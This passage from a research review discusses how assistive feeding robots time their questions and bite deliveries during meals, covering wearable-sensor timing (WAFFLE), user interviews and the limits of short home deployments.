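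At the campus meals, the man who used voice control had to finish chewing each bite, which took about 30 seconds, and then wait for a pause in the conversation before he could send the fork away. People who used touch could send it away while they chewed, so the robot was already on its way to the next bite. Over his 15 bites, the chewing alone held up the robot for about seven and a half minutes.

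Yet he had the lowest workload score of the six. He rated physical demand and time pressure at zero, and the questionnaire has no scale for waiting for a gap in the conversation. A robot that used workload scores to decide how often to ask would have treated him as the person who minded the questions least.

The mouth joystick's user could press a button while other people talked, but not while he was chewing, because pressing it meant sucking air through a straw, which might have made him choke. After a bite, the robot's fork was also in his way, so he had to move his head around it to reach the joystick and send the fork back.

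People also forget to answer when the robot waits silently. One woman left the fork at her mouth for about a minute during a conversation before she remembered to press the button. The man with voice control talked for about two minutes while the robot stayed in front of his face. Conversation can also produce false answers. The man's phone once interpreted a number he had mentioned as a command and opened the wrong screen.

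A robot that times its questions well could be less of a burden than one that asks half as often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a question adds 1 unit of burden during a pause and 4 while the person is talking, and that half of a meal's 40 questions come at each kind of moment. The total burden is 100. Asking 20 questions with the same split would reduce it to 50, while asking all 40 during pauses would reduce it to 40, though a lively conversation may not have 40 pauses.

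At home, the co-author had five aims for his meals. He was able to eat while watching television, have dinner with a caregiver, and feed himself while a caregiver did other work. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while doing his own work, because he "had to pay attention" to the robot. He writes by dictation, which he cannot do while chewing, and he cannot read while looking at the robot.

He thought he would have managed if the researchers had not been there. He would have taken a bite, worked for 30 minutes and taken another, "guilt-free" because nobody was waiting for him. This suggests that a question is easier to tolerate if it has no deadline and the robot stays out of the way until the person answers, although food would still go cold during a long wait.

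### "Ready for the next bite?"

Every feeding robot has to determine when the person is ready for the next bite, so this is likely to be the most frequent question of the meal. A caregiver can often tell without asking. Nanavati and colleagues analysed a video of a caregiver giving a man lunch. The caregiver prepared the next bite while the man chewed, had it ready when he finished about 15 seconds later, and delivered it within three seconds.

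A feeding robot can wait for the person to press a button, which leaves little doubt about what they want. It can also watch for an open mouth, bring food at fixed intervals or try to predict when the person is ready. Padmanabha and colleagues compared the last three methods but not the button press.

The paper's own method, WAFFLE, uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone worn against the throat. It takes one second of head movement, chewing and speech and estimates how long it will be until the person wants a bite, repeating this twice a second as the spoon approaches. In the comparison, the robot moved forward if the estimate was six seconds or less and stopped otherwise.

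With the open-mouth method, the robot said "Please open your mouth when you are ready to eat", and the person had to turn towards its camera and open their mouth. With the fixed interval, it brought food every 45 seconds. Fifteen people aged 19 to 28 without motor impairments tried all three methods while strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. With each method, they took three bites while eating alone and three while talking to a researcher.

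The table gives their average ratings in company, calculated from the individual scores. A higher score is better on every line.

| Rating in company, 1 to 7 | Open mouth | Every 45 seconds | Wearable sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not distracted | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| In control | 5.1 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| No mental workload | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Natural conversation | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The sensors were significantly better than the open-mouth method on distraction, mental workload and conversation, and just as good on control. Participants therefore felt in control without having to answer a question before each bite. Two thirds ranked the sensors first for eating in company, and 87% for eating alone.

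The open-mouth ratings also suggest that the timing of requests matters apart from their number. The same people rated this method 4.9 on average for not being distracting when they ate alone, but 2.5 when they ate in company. They answered the same request the same number of times, and only the setting changed. The fixed interval, which required no answer, scored 4.5 alone and 4.7 in company.

Some of the trouble with the open-mouth method came from how this robot used it. Several people had to hold their mouths open for a long time before the camera detected it, and because the robot was at their side, they had to turn away from the person they were talking to. A faster, better-placed camera would make the question easier to answer, but the question would still interrupt someone in mid-sentence.

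The comparison of sensor-based timing with a fixed interval is the closest evidence on what a robot gains by waiting for a good moment. It tested feeding, but with people who did not need help to eat. Waiting raised the rating for control significantly, from 3.3 to 5.1. The ratings for distraction and natural conversation improved only slightly, and not significantly. With 15 people and three bites per method, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

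The schedule may also have done well because 45 seconds happened to suit a conversation. Eight people said its timing was right when they ate in company, and eight said the same of the sensors. When they ate alone, everyone found the schedule late. One participant, who paused to think while speaking, preferred the schedule because it was predictable. The sensors apparently registered those pauses as readiness for a bite, and the participant felt the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

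SoNNET, an earlier system from Ondras and colleagues (2022), used cameras and microphones on the table to predict when to offer a bite. According to Padmanabha and colleagues, people preferred it to an open-mouth method and a fixed interval, but most of its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the open-mouth method.

WAFFLE's predictions are not very accurate. They were off by 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for a model that always gives the same estimate. With the six-second limit, the robot's decisions to move or stop matched those of people controlling it about two thirds of the time. The robot acts first and lets the person correct it, and participants could accept its errors because correcting a wrong start took very little effort. If the robot set off too early, the person only had to keep chewing or talking and it would stop.

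The correction works less well for someone who doesn't want the bite. One participant pointed out that to refuse food they would have to talk or chew, "or pretend" to. Another found that they had to stay unnaturally still to be fed. Someone with a tremor might have the same problem, since the team trained the model on people without impairments. Users of such a system would still need an explicit way to say yes or no.

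The man and woman who had used FEAST tried the sensors at home, taking six bites alone and six in company. He chose the most cautious setting and she chose the most assertive, and both were happy with the timing. In company, they rated it 7 and 5 for not being distracting, and 6 and 5 for control. She liked not having to "stop what I was doing and do a specific action". She said some of her caregivers offer her food while she is still chewing or talking, so a robot's occasional mistakes may not seem intrusive to her.

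For these two people, the team made the robot complete its movement once the fork was within five centimetres of the mouth, because people in the earlier trials had accidentally stopped the spoon by opening their mouths in anticipation. The change fixed that, but talking or chewing no longer stopped the robot in the last five centimetres, where a mistake matters most, so an emergency button is still necessary.

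These experiments dealt with when the robot should deliver food, not when it should ask questions. The robot could use the same sensors to delay a question such as "Strawberry or apple?" until the person stops talking. Ghose's kitchen robot spaces out its questions but does not check whether the person is in the middle of a sentence.

### Anticipating or asking in company

Two interview studies asked people with disabilities what they would want from a robot at a shared meal. In 2023, Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues showed participants videos of imagined meals with a feeding robot and other diners. According to a summary by Kashyap and colleagues, participants wanted the robot to stay in the background. They valued unobtrusive controls such as a button, which they saw as reliable, and worried that spoken commands would disrupt the conversation.

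Kashyap's team asked six people to describe an ideal restaurant meal with a robot, while an AI tool turned their descriptions into pictures. Four needed help throughout a meal, and the other two needed it only for tasks such as cutting food or drinking. The participants wanted many ways to instruct the robot but very little communication from it. One suggested that it should "just beep", and another wanted a red, yellow or green light to show what it was about to do.

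Whether participants wanted the robot to anticipate their needs or wait for instructions depended on the task. One woman imagined a robot so intuitive that it would hand over her coffee when she thought about it. But she expected the diner to tell the robot to raise the glass for a toast. Participants generally wanted the robot to support social gestures like this without starting them. Others at the table are likely to see a toast as coming from the diner, so a robot that began one unprompted would be speaking for the diner.

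Participants also expected their needs to change with tiredness. One said she could press buttons when she felt well but might need more help with choosing when she was tired. Another said his friends can tell when he is fatigued because he is less lively in conversation or his hand shakes more. Participants wanted the robot to notice how they were doing and to check in occasionally. A robot that followed this advice would ask less and make more decisions itself as the person tired, which most systems that calculate when to ask do not do.

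A robot could silently announce an action by turning on a light before it moves, then go ahead unless the person objects. This would work only if the person were looking toward the light, and someone deep in conversation may not be.

These preferences are for a robot that nobody has used. An imagined robot never makes mistakes, so it is easy to want one that anticipates everything. Interviews like these can show what people would find embarrassing or intrusive, but not how many mistakes they would accept to avoid being asked questions. The man who used a real robot at home wanted to make some decisions himself again because he had seen it fail.

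### What a week can show about months

A short deployment can reveal problems that nobody had thought of. Over five days, one man could watch television but not work while the robot fed him, and he preferred rearranging the arm's positions to giving repeated commands. Five days is too short to tell whether he would tire of the robot's questions over several months.

Suppose questions raise someone's workload rating by one point a week, and the rating varies at random from meal to meal with a standard deviation of 10 points. During a five-day deployment, the rating would rise by less than one point. With ratings from ten meals, the rise would have to reach about 23 points before a standard test could distinguish it from chance. Over six months, the same weekly rise would add up to about 25 points, and one rating a week would probably be enough to detect it. Nanavati and colleagues report no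 ratings from home, so their deployment could not have shown even a steep rise.

The man who used that robot at home had helped design it. He understood it unusually well and wanted it to succeed, so a new user might find its questions more of a burden. But he felt hurried because researchers were waiting, so someone eating alone might find the questions easier. Practice could also help, as it did for people who steered Kim's robot arm for three weeks. It isn't clear which of these effects would be larger.

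Whether the robot gets used also depends on caregivers. The user said that his caregivers would reasonably prefer to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long, and one caregiver said that there was no time to set it up on rushed days. If someone stopped using the robot after two months, fatigue with its questions would be only one possible reason.

In a longer study, researchers could learn a lot without asking users many more questions. The app could record which confirmations people switch off and when, how long they leave a question waiting, and whether they use the robot less at busy meals. Someone who goes from five inputs per bite to two over three months may trust the robot more or be tired of answering it, so the researchers would still need to ask people why from time to time. They should also interview people who drop out. Otherwise the results would come only from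 those who could tolerate the questions, and the burden would seem to fall over time even if it had not changed for anyone.
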